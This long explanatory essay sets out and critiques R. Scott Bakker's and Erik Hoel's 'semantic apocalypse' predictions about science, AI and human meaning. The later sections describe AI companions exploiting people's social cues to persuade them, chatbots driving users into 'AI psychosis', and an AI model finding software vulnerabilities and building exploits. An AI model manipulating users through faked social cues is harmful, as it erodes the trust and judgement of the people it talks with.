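# The semantic apocalypse: R. Scott Bakker and Erik Hoel on AI and the loss of human meaning

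## Two predictions that share a name

"Semantic apocalypse" is the name of two different predictions about what science and artificial intelligence (AI) will do to human meaning. R. Scott Bakker, a Canadian fantasy novelist and philosopher, made the first, and Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, made the second about a decade later.

Bakker predicts that people will lose the ability to make sense of each other as minds. He blames the advance of science and technology, above all AI, for changing the environment in which humans evolved to trust, judge and blame one another. In a blog post, *Enlightenment How?* (rsbakker, 2018), he described the result as "the collapse of our ability to trust and believe", and called it a worst-case scenario from which he saw no way out. "Meaning" in this sense covers whatever people attribute to each other when they treat each other as minds, such as beliefs,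 reasons, intentions and guilt. He contrasted this collapse with an ordinary apocalypse like the one in the television series *The Walking Dead*, where civilisation has fallen to zombies but the survivors can still read one another shrewdly.

Hoel predicts that art and language will lose meaning because AI systems copy human work cheaply and without limit, a narrower cause than Bakker's. By "meaning" he refers to the felt significance of a work, such as the longing he hears in the music of Hildegard von Bingen, a medieval abbess who composed liturgies. *The semantic apocalypse* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2019) says a machine's imitation of her would be "all syntax but no semantics", meaning all form and no significance.

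Either prediction could come true without the other. Someone might lose all feeling for poetry and still know when a neighbour is lying.

### Heuristics, cues and intentional cognition

Bakker's version uses two terms from psychology and one of his own. A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut that solves a problem from very little information and works only where that information is a reliable guide. A *cue* is a small observable sign, such as a smile or a tone of voice, that triggers an automatic judgement. *Intentional cognition*, Bakker's term, is the set of heuristics people use to explain behaviour through beliefs, desires, choices and blame, without knowing its physical causes.

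A teacher sees that a pupil hands in no homework and yawns through lessons, and decides that the pupil is lazy. The teacher is using a heuristic, with the yawns and missing homework as cues. The teacher knows nothing about what is going on in the pupil's brain and doesn't need to, because calling the pupil lazy is enough to predict next week's homework and help decide what to do about it. If a psychologist then diagnoses a learning disability, it becomes unfair to call the pupil lazy, even though the pupil's behaviour hasn't changed.

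Bakker himself used the example of the lazy pupil in *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, an interview Krašovec and Bauer conducted for the journal *Šum*. He said that once an action has a causal explanation in the brain, people stop counting it as intentional and no longer think it proper to judge the person's character by it, which is why the teacher has a change of heart. He conceded that this was a simplistic toy model, but thought it a good one. The problem, he argued, is that every failure has some cause in the brain, and science keeps finding more of these causes.

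Bakker described ordinary conversation to Krašovec and Bauer in the same terms. One person's remark, he said, cues an assumption in the other, whose reply cues an assumption in the first, and so on. Neither sees anything of the other's brain, though people like to suppose that they look into each other's minds when they talk. The exchange usually ends well because both people belong to the same species and share enough background for the cues to be reliable.

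Very slight cues can trigger intentional cognition, even when there is no mind to understand. Bakker has more than once pointed to a short animation that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel used in 1944, in which a few geometric shapes move around a screen. Nearly everyone who watches it sees a drama of lovers and a bully, though the shapes have no minds.

### History of the term

Bakker says he coined the term "semantic apocalypse" in *Neuropath*, his 2008 thriller. He had gone to Vanderbilt University some years earlier to do a doctorate in philosophy, but he made his name with fantasy novels and says he is not an academic.

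Later in 2008 Bakker presented the idea in a lecture, "The End of the World As We Know It: Neuroscience and the Semantic Apocalypse", at the University of Western Ontario's Centre for the Study of Theory and Criticism. Nick Srnicek and Ali McMillan gave replies. A week later Srnicek (2008), in *The Semantic Apocalypse*, posted the lecture and both replies on the blog Speculative Heresy. He wrote that Bakker aimed to provoke critical theorists out of their self-contentment. Many of them regarded poststructuralism, the largely French body of thought that questions fixed meanings and the unified self, as about as radical as criticism of the human subject could get. Bakker argued that the findings of neuroscience went much further. Srnicek also reported that the philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger said *Neuropath* had "emotionally hurt and disturbed" him and that people should think twice before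 reading it.

Bakker's disagreement with theorists follows from his account of heuristics. He told Krašovec and Bauer that intentional cognition is a set of practical tools for getting along with people. In his view, philosophers use the same tools to ask what knowledge or meaning is, but the tools are shortcuts that evolved to skip the details, so they can't reveal them. He thinks this is why philosophers still argue over the problems Aristotle raised in *On the Soul*.

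He developed the idea for years on his blog, Three Pound Brain. synthetic_zero's *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* (2015) reproduces a comment in which he says that he had been searching for years for a "master argument" and might now have one. His fullest statement of the idea is *Enlightenment How?* (March 2018), a review of the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*. The *Šum* interview dates from about the same time, since synthetic_zero reposted it that June as *ŠUM#9 interview with R. Scott Bakker* (2018). The podcast Other Life, which also interviewed him, referred its listeners to the Pinker review and to a post titled "What is the Semantic Apocalypse?"

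Hoel first used the phrase in a 2019 blog essay, after reading poems by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The blog no longer exists, but he later made the essay the first post in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. In March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator, and people used it to redraw their family photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Hoel responded in the newsletter with *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, in which he declared that his prophecy was coming true. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, reprinted the essay as *Studio Ghibli style and the draining of meaning*.

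Hoel doesn't mention Bakker or say where the phrase came from in either essay. Bakker used it eleven years earlier, but that alone doesn't show whether Hoel had come across it somewhere or thought of it himself.

Bakker returned to the subject in May 2025, after posting nothing since February 2020, with a few angry lines about simulated crises that earn advertising money online. He called this "stage one of the Semantic Apocalypse". In September 2025 he added an essay on artificial friends that he thought he had written in 2017 and then lost in a computer failure. In April 2026 he warned in *The ‘Sapir Line’ and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse* (Bakker, 2026) that AI was about to decode the unspoken signals on which human cooperation depends. None of these posts mentions Hoel.

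### The Argument in *Neuropath*

Bakker put the idea into fiction before he defended it in essays, and the fiction shows more vividly what he fears. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern covers both *Neuropath* and the fantasy novels in a long critical review, *The Second Apocalypse*.

The hero of *Neuropath* is Thomas Bible, a disillusioned professor of psychology in a near future of terrorism and global warming. At college he and his friend Neil Cassidy took a course on apocalypses. Their professor ended it with one he had invented, the semantic apocalypse, in which technology gains such control over mental states that everyone can see that human values are illusions. The two friends kept debating whether the view of the mind behind this idea is correct, and they call the debate "the Argument". Thomas once defended this bleak view but gave it up as he grew older, while Neil went into secret military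 research and became certain of it.

Neil holds that love, personality and values have no existence beyond the workings of the brain. If he is right, a machine that can alter those workings can rewrite a person. SF Encyclopedia's *Bakker, R Scott* describes his thesis a little differently, as the claim that consciousness itself is an illusion generated by the brain's wiring. Neil sets out to prove this by experimenting on people Thomas knows. He uses a much stronger version of transcranial magnetic stimulation, a real technique that alters brain activity with magnetic pulses through the skull. He makes one victim feel pain as pleasure and gives another an unbroken sense of God's presence.

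The case closest to Bakker's prediction is Theodoros Gyges, a billionaire whom Neil has left unable to recognise anyone. Gyges can see faces, but from one second to the next they all look like strangers' faces, including his own in the mirror. "For me, there is no you", he tells Thomas. Thomas later explains to an FBI agent that without recognition there are no people, only brains bumping into brains. Bakker expects whole societies to lose this recognition too, through a change in their surroundings rather than through injury.

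Thomas defends meaning, but he has to explain the science behind each crime to the agent. He keeps finding himself making Neil's argument, until he can no longer persuade himself that he really loves his children.

The novel's second invention is a "low-field" version of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used more to read brains than to rewrite them. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and it currently requires a person to lie inside a large magnet. According to an encyclopedia article on Bakker, mirrored at Knowledge (XXG), he argued that this kind of scanning could eventually let institutions manipulate people on a new scale. Advertisers have long paired products with pleasant things so that people associate the two. An institution with live data from its customers' brains would have far more information for building such associations.

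Bakker's prediction changed between the novel and the later essays. In the professor's course, the apocalypse comes when people see the truth about themselves, so somebody has to demonstrate it to them. By the time Bakker spoke to Krašovec and Bauer, he expected advancing technology to "make the Argument for me". In this version, the apocalypse requires only that people's judgements of each other stop working, not that anyone accept a theory of mind.

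### Kellhus and the darkness that comes before

The fantasy series The Second Apocalypse is older than the term "semantic apocalypse". SF Encyclopedia dates its first volume, *The Darkness That Comes Before*, to 2003 and its seventh, *The Unholy Consult*, to 2017. The central figure, Kellhus, is a warrior-monk of the Dûnyain, a secluded order that teaches that what comes before determines what comes after. People cannot see the causes of their thoughts, which are the "darkness" of the first volume's title, so they take the thoughts to be their own.

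The Dûnyain train themselves to see those causes in themselves and in others. This lets Kellhus steer ordinary people while they believe they are choosing freely. The conversations in Bakker's interview were fair because each speaker was equally blind to what moved the other, but Kellhus can see what moves the people he talks to. He needs no force, and his followers notice nothing to resist, because his influence feels to them like their own conviction. He leads a great crusade to prevent the end of the world, but ends up bringing it about.

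In April 2026 Bakker himself linked Kellhus to AI, calling him "an intuitive fictional analogue to a counter-intuitive real world predicament". He regretted that talks with Starz and Amazon about screen adaptations had failed, because he had hoped the character would give the public a reference point for discussing machines that can identify people's triggers better than people can.

Gwern's review of *The Second Apocalypse* traces much of this to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, which are also about how anyone can be free in a world where everything has a cause. In Herbert's novels humanity slowly grows into freedom, while Bakker's characters escape only by dying. Gwern calls *Neuropath* a "skeleton key" to the fantasy series and judges that most of the science in *Neuropath* has aged well. Gwern's exceptions are some claims about oestrogen and ovulation that later researchers failed to replicate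 and, less certainly, Benjamin Libet's experiments on free will, which seemed to show brain activity building up before people were aware of deciding to move.

Gwern is much harder on the philosophy. Compatibilists hold that people can choose freely and be responsible for their choices even though those choices have causes. Some characters in *Neuropath* more or less take this view. They listen to Thomas, agree that they are material beings whose every belief has a cause, and "shrug their shoulders and go on". Thomas has no good reply to them. Gwern asks what Thomas would have preferred, since a decision without a cause would hardly be more his own. Gwern calls Bakker a disappointed gnostic, after the ancient sects who believed that the true self is imprisoned in a corrupt material world. On this reading, Bakker still longs for an uncaused soul and is disgusted to find only a brain.

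That may well be right about the novels, but a prediction does not become less likely because its author is gloomy. The point about compatibilism is more serious, and it seriously weakens the Argument as Neil makes it, because a feeling can have a cause in the brain without being an illusion. It weakens the version in *Enlightenment How?* less. There Bakker grants that philosophers can define responsibility so that it fits with causes, but replies that a definition doesn't change the reflexes. The teacher who has read the diagnosis may adopt any theory of responsibility and still not know whether to scold the pupil.

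## Bakker's argument that human self-understanding depends on stable surroundings

On Bakker's account, the teacher who can no longer tell whether to scold a pupil is in much the same position as a frog that mistakes a fishhook for a fly. As a boy, Bakker caught frogs by swinging a hook on a string over the edge of a pond. In his blog post *Flies, Frogs, and Fishhooks*, he explains why this was so easy. Frogs evolved to catch flies with as little effort as possible, so they strike at whatever looks roughly like one. Fishhooks played no part in their evolution, so they never acquired a way to tell hooks from flies. When hooks appeared in their pond, the frogs were fooled even though their eyes worked as well as ever.

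Bakker uses *cognitive ecology* to mean a mind's capacities together with the surroundings they rely on. The boys changed the frogs' cognitive ecology without altering the frogs' brains. Bakker thinks scientists and engineers are doing the same to people, and that people are poorly equipped to notice.

### Blind Brain Theory

He bases this view on what he calls Blind Brain Theory, which starts from the premise that the brain is far too complicated to keep track of its own workings. In a March 2018 post on the philosopher David Chalmers, Bakker argued that human ancestors had to monitor their own minds only for a few practical purposes, such as keeping quiet at dinner or working out why an ambush had failed, and did not need to know what their brains were doing. Evolution therefore left people with a handful of shortcuts for understanding themselves, much like the ones they use to understand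 each other.

People get no warning of what these shortcuts leave out. *Scott's Aliens*, a post on Peter Hankins's blog Conscious Entities, retells Bakker's example of Aristotle, who argued that the earth must be still because, if it moved, the stars would shift against one another like objects in a landscape seen from a train. *Scott's Aliens* calls the reasoning sound, but Aristotle had no way of knowing how far away the stars are, so he mistook a shift too small to see for no shift at all. Bakker thinks people make the same mistake when they look inward. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee sees nothing causing the choice and concludes that it had no cause.

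As evidence that self-knowledge is this patchy, Bakker (2017), in *From Scripture to Fantasy*, cites a finding discussed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When patients look back on a painful medical procedure, their ratings depend on how bad the pain was at its worst and at the end, not on how long it lasted. They may remember twenty minutes of pain as no worse than ten. Bakker asks why people who can't keep track of how long they were in pain should expect to discover the nature of experience by reflecting on it. This is a fair warning to philosophers who trust introspection, but misjudging a pain is a much smaller error than being wrong about whether beliefs exist. The finding also relies on patients' reports of what they felt.

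In his interview with Krašovec and Bauer, Bakker said that the theory is empirical and that he expects neuroscientists to settle it. He also pointed out that people who are talking are unaware even of their own tongues moving. To show what their exchange of cues achieves, he gave the example of a man who tells his friend that there is a tiger in the bushes. If there is one, both men can now take it for granted and plan to hunt it without mentioning again that it exists. If the man has made up the tiger to keep his friend away from some buried treasure, the friend still stays out of the bushes, but the two no longer have the same picture of their surroundings. Bakker calls both remarks manipulation. Only the honest one gives the men something they can build on together, because they share a world in which those words are a reliable sign of a tiger.

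### The argument in two versions

Bakker's "master argument" appeared in September 2015 in a comment on the blog Enemy Industry, which synthetic_zero reposted. Its target was transhumanism, the movement that wants to improve human bodies and minds through technology. In plainer words than his, it runs as follows:

1. Heuristics depend on a stable background that their users take for granted.
2. People understand each other by means of heuristics.
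3. So their understanding of each other depends on a stable background.
4. Transhumanism transforms that background.
5. So transhumanism entails the collapse of people's ability to understand each other.

In March 2018, Bakker turned the argument against Pinker's optimism about the Enlightenment in *Enlightenment How? Pinker's Tutelary Natures*. This version of the argument concerns scientific progress rather than transhumanism. Bakker argued that scientific progress entails the collapse of intentional cognition because it continually changes things that intentional cognition needs to stay constant.

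He then said that this was too simple, because intentional cognition depends on the state of the brain as well as on the surroundings, as anyone who has watched a relative decline after a stroke knows. It also depends on company, and prisoners in solitary confinement, deprived of social cues, eventually begin to invent them. And if science can change the brain, people might re-engineer their minds to adapt to their new surroundings. Bakker therefore qualified his conclusion to say that the collapse follows "short remedial constitutive transformations", meaning unless people alter their own minds to suit their new surroundings.

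By the end of the post, Bakker had withdrawn the qualification. He argued that each person is part of everyone else's surroundings, so re-engineering some minds changes the conditions under which all the others work. If the changes never stop, the repairs can never catch up.

### The missing premise

Neither version is valid as it stands. A heuristic depends on particular features of its surroundings and can keep working when many others change. Frogs can still catch flies in a pond with a new jetty. Writing, cities and telephones transformed human life, yet people can still tell when a friend is annoyed. Bakker grants that technological change has so far left intentional cognition "largely intact". To conclude that further change will cause a collapse, he needs to show that it will affect the features on which people's cues depend, and that it will come faster than people can learn and institutions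 can adjust.

Bakker has a good answer to half of this objection. In every earlier upheaval, people's brains stayed much alike and nobody could see into them. Scientists changed nearly everything in the human environment except humans themselves. Now they are learning how brains work, a first step towards changing them. If Bakker is right that the cues stayed reliable because brains were alike and hidden, then the fact that people coped with the telephone is little reassurance.

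Bakker has much less to offer on speed. In *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism*, from the autumn of 2015, he coined "anarcho-ecology" for surroundings too variable for human heuristics to work in at all. Such surroundings are certainly possible, because a cue is useless once its connection to what it indicates keeps changing. His comment on the master argument describes how they might come about. The philosopher David Roden calls an extreme capacity to reshape oneself "hyperplasticity". If the meaning of a smile depended on how the person smiling had changed his brain that morning, nobody could learn to read smiles.

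The argument works for a world like that, but Bakker doesn't show that the actual world will become one, let alone that it is close to doing so. In the 2018 post he asks how far and how fast humanity can go before its cognitive ecology is no longer recognisably human. He calls this the big question but doesn't answer it. He has therefore made a case for a serious risk, but "entails" is too strong.

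### The pupil and the offender

Bakker uses the examples from schools and courts to argue that the damage has begun, well before anyone re-engineers a brain. Both involve what he calls *deep information*, knowledge of the physical causes of behaviour, which human ancestors did not have. He argues that this knowledge creates *crash spaces*, situations that trigger a heuristic that no longer solves the problem.

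To explain why learning the cause of an action could do harm, Bakker argues that people have two separate ways of making sense of behaviour, one through reasons and choices and the other through causes. He cites research on Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that leaves people poor at intuitive physics but not at intuitive psychology. In *If Free-Will were a Heuristic…* (December 2019), Bakker adds that letting causes override talk of choice was useful when people could see very few causes. If a man behaved strangely after a blow to the head, his companions had good reason to stop blaming him. Now that scientists can find causes for any behaviour, an exception once made for a few people could extend to everyone.

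Bakker's everyday example is the lazy pupil. Teachers excuse a steadily growing number of pupils, a trend he describes with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "creeping exculpation". He asks whether teachers should stop judging pupils' characters altogether, but neither yes nor no feels right to him. He thinks schools can only set rules for such judgments and keep revising them.

But the pupil may be better off even though the teacher has lost a confident judgement. A diagnosis may bring him more suitable teaching, which calling him lazy never did. Bakker concedes that there was never a golden age when moral instincts fitted their circumstances perfectly. His toy model is also too broad. Teachers excuse a pupil with dyslexia much more readily than one who was up all night playing games, though the second pupil's yawns have causes in the brain too. People seem to distinguish between causes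 that excuse and causes that don't. They may find this harder as the list of known causes grows, but Bakker offers no experiment to show it.

His second example comes from criminal law. Two centuries ago, he writes, a court would have convicted a man who killed while acting out a dream. Today doctors might diagnose "homicidal somnambulism" and the man might well go free. Bakker cites a 2016 study by the legal scholar Nita Farahany, who found that the number of judicial opinions mentioning neuroscientific evidence more than doubled between 2005 and 2012, and that such evidence was associated with milder outcomes, especially in sentencing. These figures are old, and they can't show that the brain evidence caused the leniency, since defence lawyers may have used it mainly in cases where they already had a good chance of a milder outcome.

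The same kind of evidence can also work against an offender. According to a 2013 study that Bakker cites, prisoners with low activity in the anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain, were about twice as likely to reoffend as those with high activity. A defence lawyer can present a brain deficit as a reason to blame the defendant less, but when a parole board considers whether he is safe to release, the same deficit is a reason to keep him in prison, so the offenders least to blame may serve the longest.

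Bakker takes this as a crash of moral intuition, but there is no contradiction, because how guilty someone is and how dangerous he is are different questions. Doctors may quarantine a patient whom nobody blames for being infectious. The conflict is real, but it comes from using prison sentences both to punish guilt and to contain danger, when most people feel that the length of a sentence should match the guilt. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by holding dangerous people somewhere other than a prison. It also predates brain scans. Bakker notes that forensic psychiatrists already have ways of assessing the risk of reoffending, and he gives no case in which a parole board relied on a scan.

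Bakker also predicts that people who learn a lot about the causes of behaviour will come to see ordinary blame as cruel and outdated, while people who don't will find appeals to common sense about crime as convincing as ever. This prediction deserves more attention than he gives it. Education would increasingly divide people's moral attitudes, though people on each side could still understand one another. That would be a smaller disaster than the one Bakker has in mind, and a survey could test for it.

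### Reasons, causes and self-refutation

Some critics think Bakker has made a philosophical mistake, and that no finding about the brain could have the consequences he fears. Pinker takes this view of responsibility in *The Blank Slate*, which Bakker quotes. He argues that we can hold people responsible without solving the problem of free will, as long as we decide what doing so should achieve, such as deterring crime. *Scott's Aliens* responds similarly to Bakker's whole theory, arguing that if people lack the magical powers they thought they had, they can give the old words a more sensible meaning and go "merrily" on their way. The post attributes the remaining disagreement partly to temperament.

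Bakker replies that anyone can make up a new definition of responsibility, and that nothing will settle which is right. He argues that no definition changes people's reflexes, which he compares to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that seems to flip between two orientations however well the viewer understands the trick. The comparison is apt, but it also helps his critics. Carpenters use rulers and drawings to build boxes despite such illusions, and courts might use rules of evidence to manage persistent urges to blame.

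The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor makes a more sweeping objection, aimed at eliminative materialism, the view that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily talk about, such as beliefs, don't exist. Bakker holds a version of this view, though Egnor doesn't mention him. In a podcast conversation transcribed in Mind Matters' *Why Eliminative Materialism Cannot Be a Good Theory of the Mind* (2020), Egnor argues that without minds there are no propositions, so nobody can put forward the proposition that there are no minds. He concludes that the view is false if it is true.

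Bakker answered Egnor the same month in *Egnor Confounded*. He recalled that the mother of a girlfriend from his schooldays used to argue against his atheism by pointing out that he kept using the word "God". A word can be very useful without referring to anything, and Bakker thinks "belief" and "mind" are words of this kind, indispensable in daily life but useless in neuroscience. Insisting that he must believe in beliefs because he uses the word assumes what Egnor set out to prove.

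Bakker is right about that, but he still has to explain what makes his own theory true if truth is only another shortcut. His later version of the prediction, however, doesn't depend on his theory of mind. Even if beliefs are real, the faces, voices and habits people use to infer them could become unreliable.

The remaining objection of this kind goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the causes of people's actions from their reasons for acting. El Baroni applied this distinction to the semantic apocalypse in *Neuropath* in a lecture at the Rietveld Academie, *Neuro-Reason. Sellars' Legacy and its Implications for Art*. He said that neuroscientists explain what causes behaviour, while ideas such as freedom and agency grew out of people reasoning with one another over history. Sellars hoped to combine causes and reasons into a single view of humanity in which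 the science would not overwhelm the reasons.

Bakker has answered a similar argument from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who maintains that free will concerns whole actions, like deciding to catch a lizard, and that the few hundred milliseconds of brain activity before a movement have no bearing on it. In *Eliminativist Interventions* (December 2019), Bakker agrees that a lizard hunter has no use for neuroscience while everything is working normally. But if the hunter gets sunstroke, people immediately explain his behaviour by what is happening in his body. Both kinds of explanation apply to the same man, and Bakker thinks the causal one will win more and more often. The Sellarsian can fairly reply that it doesn't have to. Whether it will depends on what people do when they have both explanations, which neither side can find out by analysing concepts.

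### Re-engineered minds and new tools

If the surroundings no longer suit the mind, people could try to change the mind. Bakker attributes this hope to transhumanists, citing the philosopher Allen Buchanan's *Better than Human* (2011). His reply, which he calls the Augmentation Paradox, is that the more people improve one inherited capacity, the more they degrade every other capacity that relied on its old form. If some people had their capacity for embarrassment removed, they might be happier and more confident, but others could no longer tell from a blush that they knew they had done wrong. Bakker's own example is psychopaths, whose different way of handling moral problems already makes life harder for the people around them.

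Bakker explored the idea in a short story, *Crash Space* (2015), published in the journal Midwest Studies in Philosophy. It brings together a few people who have experimental modifications to their minds and someone who has none. The story is about autonomy, and how people's ordinary sense of which choices are their own stops being useful when they can adjust their motives by technical means. Bakker suspects that even a modest improvement, such as the ability to erase painful memories, could be disastrous if enough people had it.

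Bakker's argument depends on people changing in different ways. If everyone adopted the same modification, they could in time learn a new set of shared cues. Bakker expects people to diverge because he expects companies to sell the changes, and he quotes the historian Yuval Harari's suggestion that human experience may become "just another designable product". Divergence does seem likelier if the technology ever arrives, but it would take years, and governments could restrict the sale of modifications that made people unreadable to others.

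According to Bakker, Pinker relies on norms and institutions, such as free speech, science and democratic government, to correct for the flaws in human thinking. Bakker objects that progress created many of these flaws by changing the surroundings to which people's instincts were suited, and that each correction changes the surroundings again, so another is needed. This defeats Pinker's remedy only if the corrections cause problems about as serious as the ones they solve. Cars made it dangerous to judge by eye when to cross a road, and traffic lights largely solved that problem without creating another of the same size.

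Dennett gives a similar answer. *Dennett's Black Boxes* (Bakker, 2016) opens with T. W. Zawidzki's summary of it, which is that people have always engineered new tools for thinking when they have run up against the limits of their brains. On this view, people need only find other ways to cooperate, through better instruments, rules and habits, rather than rescue their old instincts. Bakker replies in his review of Pinker that every such aid puts one more thing between people and makes their unaided instincts less useful. That may be true, but people can still cooperate by these new means.

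In his 2015 comment, Bakker called causal cognition "the only way forward I can see". People would have to explain each other's behavior by its causes instead of by beliefs and choices. But on his theory, brains are much too complicated for anyone to do this unaided, so people would need machines to predict what their friends were about to do.

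## How AI could break the cues people use to understand each other

In his writings on AI, Bakker argues that machines can do damage similar to that of re-engineered brains by producing the signs of a mind where there is no mind. His formal argument left open how soon such damage might happen. AI could cause it sooner, because a company can release a friendlier chatbot next week, whereas a brain modification that made smiles unreadable may be decades away.

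He argues that people judge each other from very slight cues, which machines can easily produce. Companies make money by finding out which cues work best. As machines supply more of the compliments and sympathetic voices that people encounter, these cues stop indicating a person with something at stake. He concludes that people eventually can't tell whom to trust, and their moral judgements stop solving the problems they used to solve.

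### Social responses to very little

Most of Bakker's evidence for the first step is in "Artificial Meaning", his essay on artificial friends, posted in September 2025. The interview by Krašovec and Bauer cites "On Artificial Belonging", an August 2017 blog post that may be an earlier version of that essay.

The essay returns to Heider and Simmel's film, whose shapes were mostly triangles. The psychologists showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it in more or less geometric terms.

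Bakker's second example is Cyberball, a game psychologists use to study rejection. A volunteer in an fMRI scanner plays an animated game of catch with two other players, who are supposedly people on the internet but are actually controlled by a program. The two players include the volunteer for a while, then throw only to each other. Being left out hurts, and researchers have found that it activates some of the brain regions involved in physical pain.

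Bakker says the effect takes only a few pixels and a small lie, but it occurs even without the lie. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How Low Can You Go?*, told some players that they were playing with a computer, and those players still reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower self-esteem after it left them out. Bakker goes too far in calling the hurt real pain, since Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate Neural Representations for Physical Pain and Social Rejection*, could distinguish physical pain from social rejection by their patterns of brain activity. But his argument only requires that being left out of the game hurts, as the players' reports show.

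He then turns to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It picked out phrases from whatever a user typed and turned them into questions, which was enough to provoke strong emotions in many users. Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people looking for affairs, made money from programs that were not much more sophisticated. A 2015 hack revealed that the site had used more than 70,000 bots, which had apparently persuaded millions of men that women were interested in them.

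Sherry Turkle, an MIT researcher who studies people's relationships with technology, calls the cues that set off such responses "Darwinian buttons". In Bakker's account of conversation, people constantly give each other these cues.

The evidence for this first step is very good. It shows that people respond socially to machines, often when they know that machines aren't people. It doesn't show that responding this way changes what they believe, let alone that it harms their relationships with other people. Heider and Simmel's students, for example, described moving triangles as if they were in love, but didn't come to believe that triangles have feelings.

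### Companies that profit from cues

In *Enlightenment How?* (March 2018), Bakker explains that cues are easy to exploit because a shortcut that needs little information can be triggered by anyone who reproduces that information. He quotes Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry and former magician. Magicians look for the limits of people's perception, and they can make a spectator pick a particular card while the spectator feels free to pick any. Harris thinks social media platforms steer their users in much the same way. Bakker says the platforms turn crash spaces into "cheat spaces", where somebody profits each time a shortcut fails.

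Bakker thinks the internet had already done harm by changing how people reach each other. Someone with an extreme opinion once had to try it out on whoever was nearby, and most of those people would disagree. Online, they can easily find people who agree. He concedes that researchers still dispute how much social media has contributed to political division.

AI goes further by replacing the person at the other end with a machine. Bakker expects companies to sell artificial friends, since people are easier to persuade when they feel among friends. He compares these systems to invasive species, "camouflaged and carnivorous". He admits that people have always deceived each other. He also admits that some AI systems might defend their users against other systems, but he counts these defenders among the aids that make unaided instincts less useful.

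Two months later, the art journal Šum (2018) published his interview, in which he asked readers to imagine a hundred thousand chatbots for every human in ten years. With today's population, that would mean more than 800 trillion chatbots by 2028. The number is hard to take literally because one AI model can hold millions of conversations at once, so it isn't clear what counts as one chatbot. His main point was that these systems have no stake in human affairs.

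This is the most important idea in Bakker's writings on AI. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks a neighbour who was right. The neighbour knows them both and will have to live with the consequences of a bad answer, so if he says she was right, that is some evidence that she was. A chatbot's approval may feel just as good, but it is weaker evidence because the chatbot faces no consequences if it is wrong.

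Bakker told Krašovec and Bauer that moral judgement would decline gradually in some areas and catastrophically in others. He used Spike Jonze's film *Her*, about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, to illustrate how readily people imagine a mind that isn't there. The audience first takes the system for a machine, then for a person, and then for a machine again when it outgrows human company. Bakker thinks the film should have been called *Me!*, because the viewers create the person themselves.

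His evidence that the damage has begun is much weaker. "Artificial Meaning" cites loneliness among teenagers with smartphones, young Japanese men who avoid relationships, and a Canadian census in which, he says, more than 28 per cent of Canadians lived alone. That figure was the share of households with one member, and the share of people living alone was about half as large. All these trends began before chatbots worked well, so AI can't have caused them.

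### Mythos and the "Sapir Line"

In April 2026 Bakker decided that the crisis had arrived. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company didn't release it to the public. In "Mythos and the End of Free-Range AI", Bakker argued that software had been safe only because nobody could find most of its flaws. He thinks people have depended on the same kind of ignorance. Their social reflexes can be exploited, but until now only by other people, who think slowly and don't understand the reflexes either.

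He gets some of the facts about Mythos wrong. He says that in a few weeks it found thousands of "zero-day exploits" in every operating system, browser and app it examined. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, while an exploit is a working way to attack it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser and some other important software. It also reported many exploits, but didn't claim one for every flaw.

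Bakker contrasts these thousands with the 90 zero-days that Google found in 2025, but *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted only flaws that attackers had used. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison. Anthropic's previous model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and complains that Anthropic has withheld the details.

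Even if Anthropic is right about the model, finding flaws in software is very different from finding them in people. Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and tries again if the guess was wrong. For the kind of flaw they mostly looked for, another tool reliably confirms whether the program has failed. Nobody can read a person's code or restart a person after a failed attempt. Companies do experiment on their users, but the results come slowly. A trick that works on one user also may not work on the next, whereas an attack on one copy of Firefox will generally work on the others. The comparison does support Bakker in one respect, because human reflexes can't be repaired the way a browser can.

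Bakker also thinks that anyone could develop "AI psychosis", in which a user becomes delusional over long conversations with a chatbot, and he objects when people blame it on the user's vulnerability. As evidence, he cites false confessions. He says that about a quarter of the prisoners the Innocence Project has helped to free had confessed because detectives used methods designed to break them down, such as threatening to charge a spouse. These cases show that ordinary people can be made to act against their own interests, but the detectives had power over suspects who couldn't leave the room, whereas a chatbot's user can end the conversation.

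Bakker forecast that either governments would make consumer AI illegal and research would become as secret as nuclear weapons work, or things would "really start to fall apart". Seven weeks later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic said it had added safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model. Consumer AI is still legal in December 2026, so the first half of the forecast has not come true. Bakker gave no date or measure for the second half, so it can't be tested.

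Five days after the Mythos post, Bakker warned about unspoken signals. The linguist Edward Sapir described gesture as a code "written nowhere, known by none, and understood by all". Bakker dates the remark to 1947, but it comes from "The Unconscious Patterning of Behavior in Society", an essay of the late 1920s. Bakker turns the description into a requirement, which he calls Sapir's Line. He thinks the code helps people cooperate only as long as nobody can read it. Once companies can read it, he writes, people will become less and less able to act together, though they will feel no coercion.

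That requirement seems too strong. Actors and con artists have always known parts of the code, and psychologists have studied facial expressions for decades, without cooperation breaking down. Bakker also fails to separate reading cues from faking them. A machine that can read faces may learn that a customer is lonely and sell him something, but his friends can still see from his face that he is lonely. The code fails only if machines send so many false signals that people stop believing the true ones.

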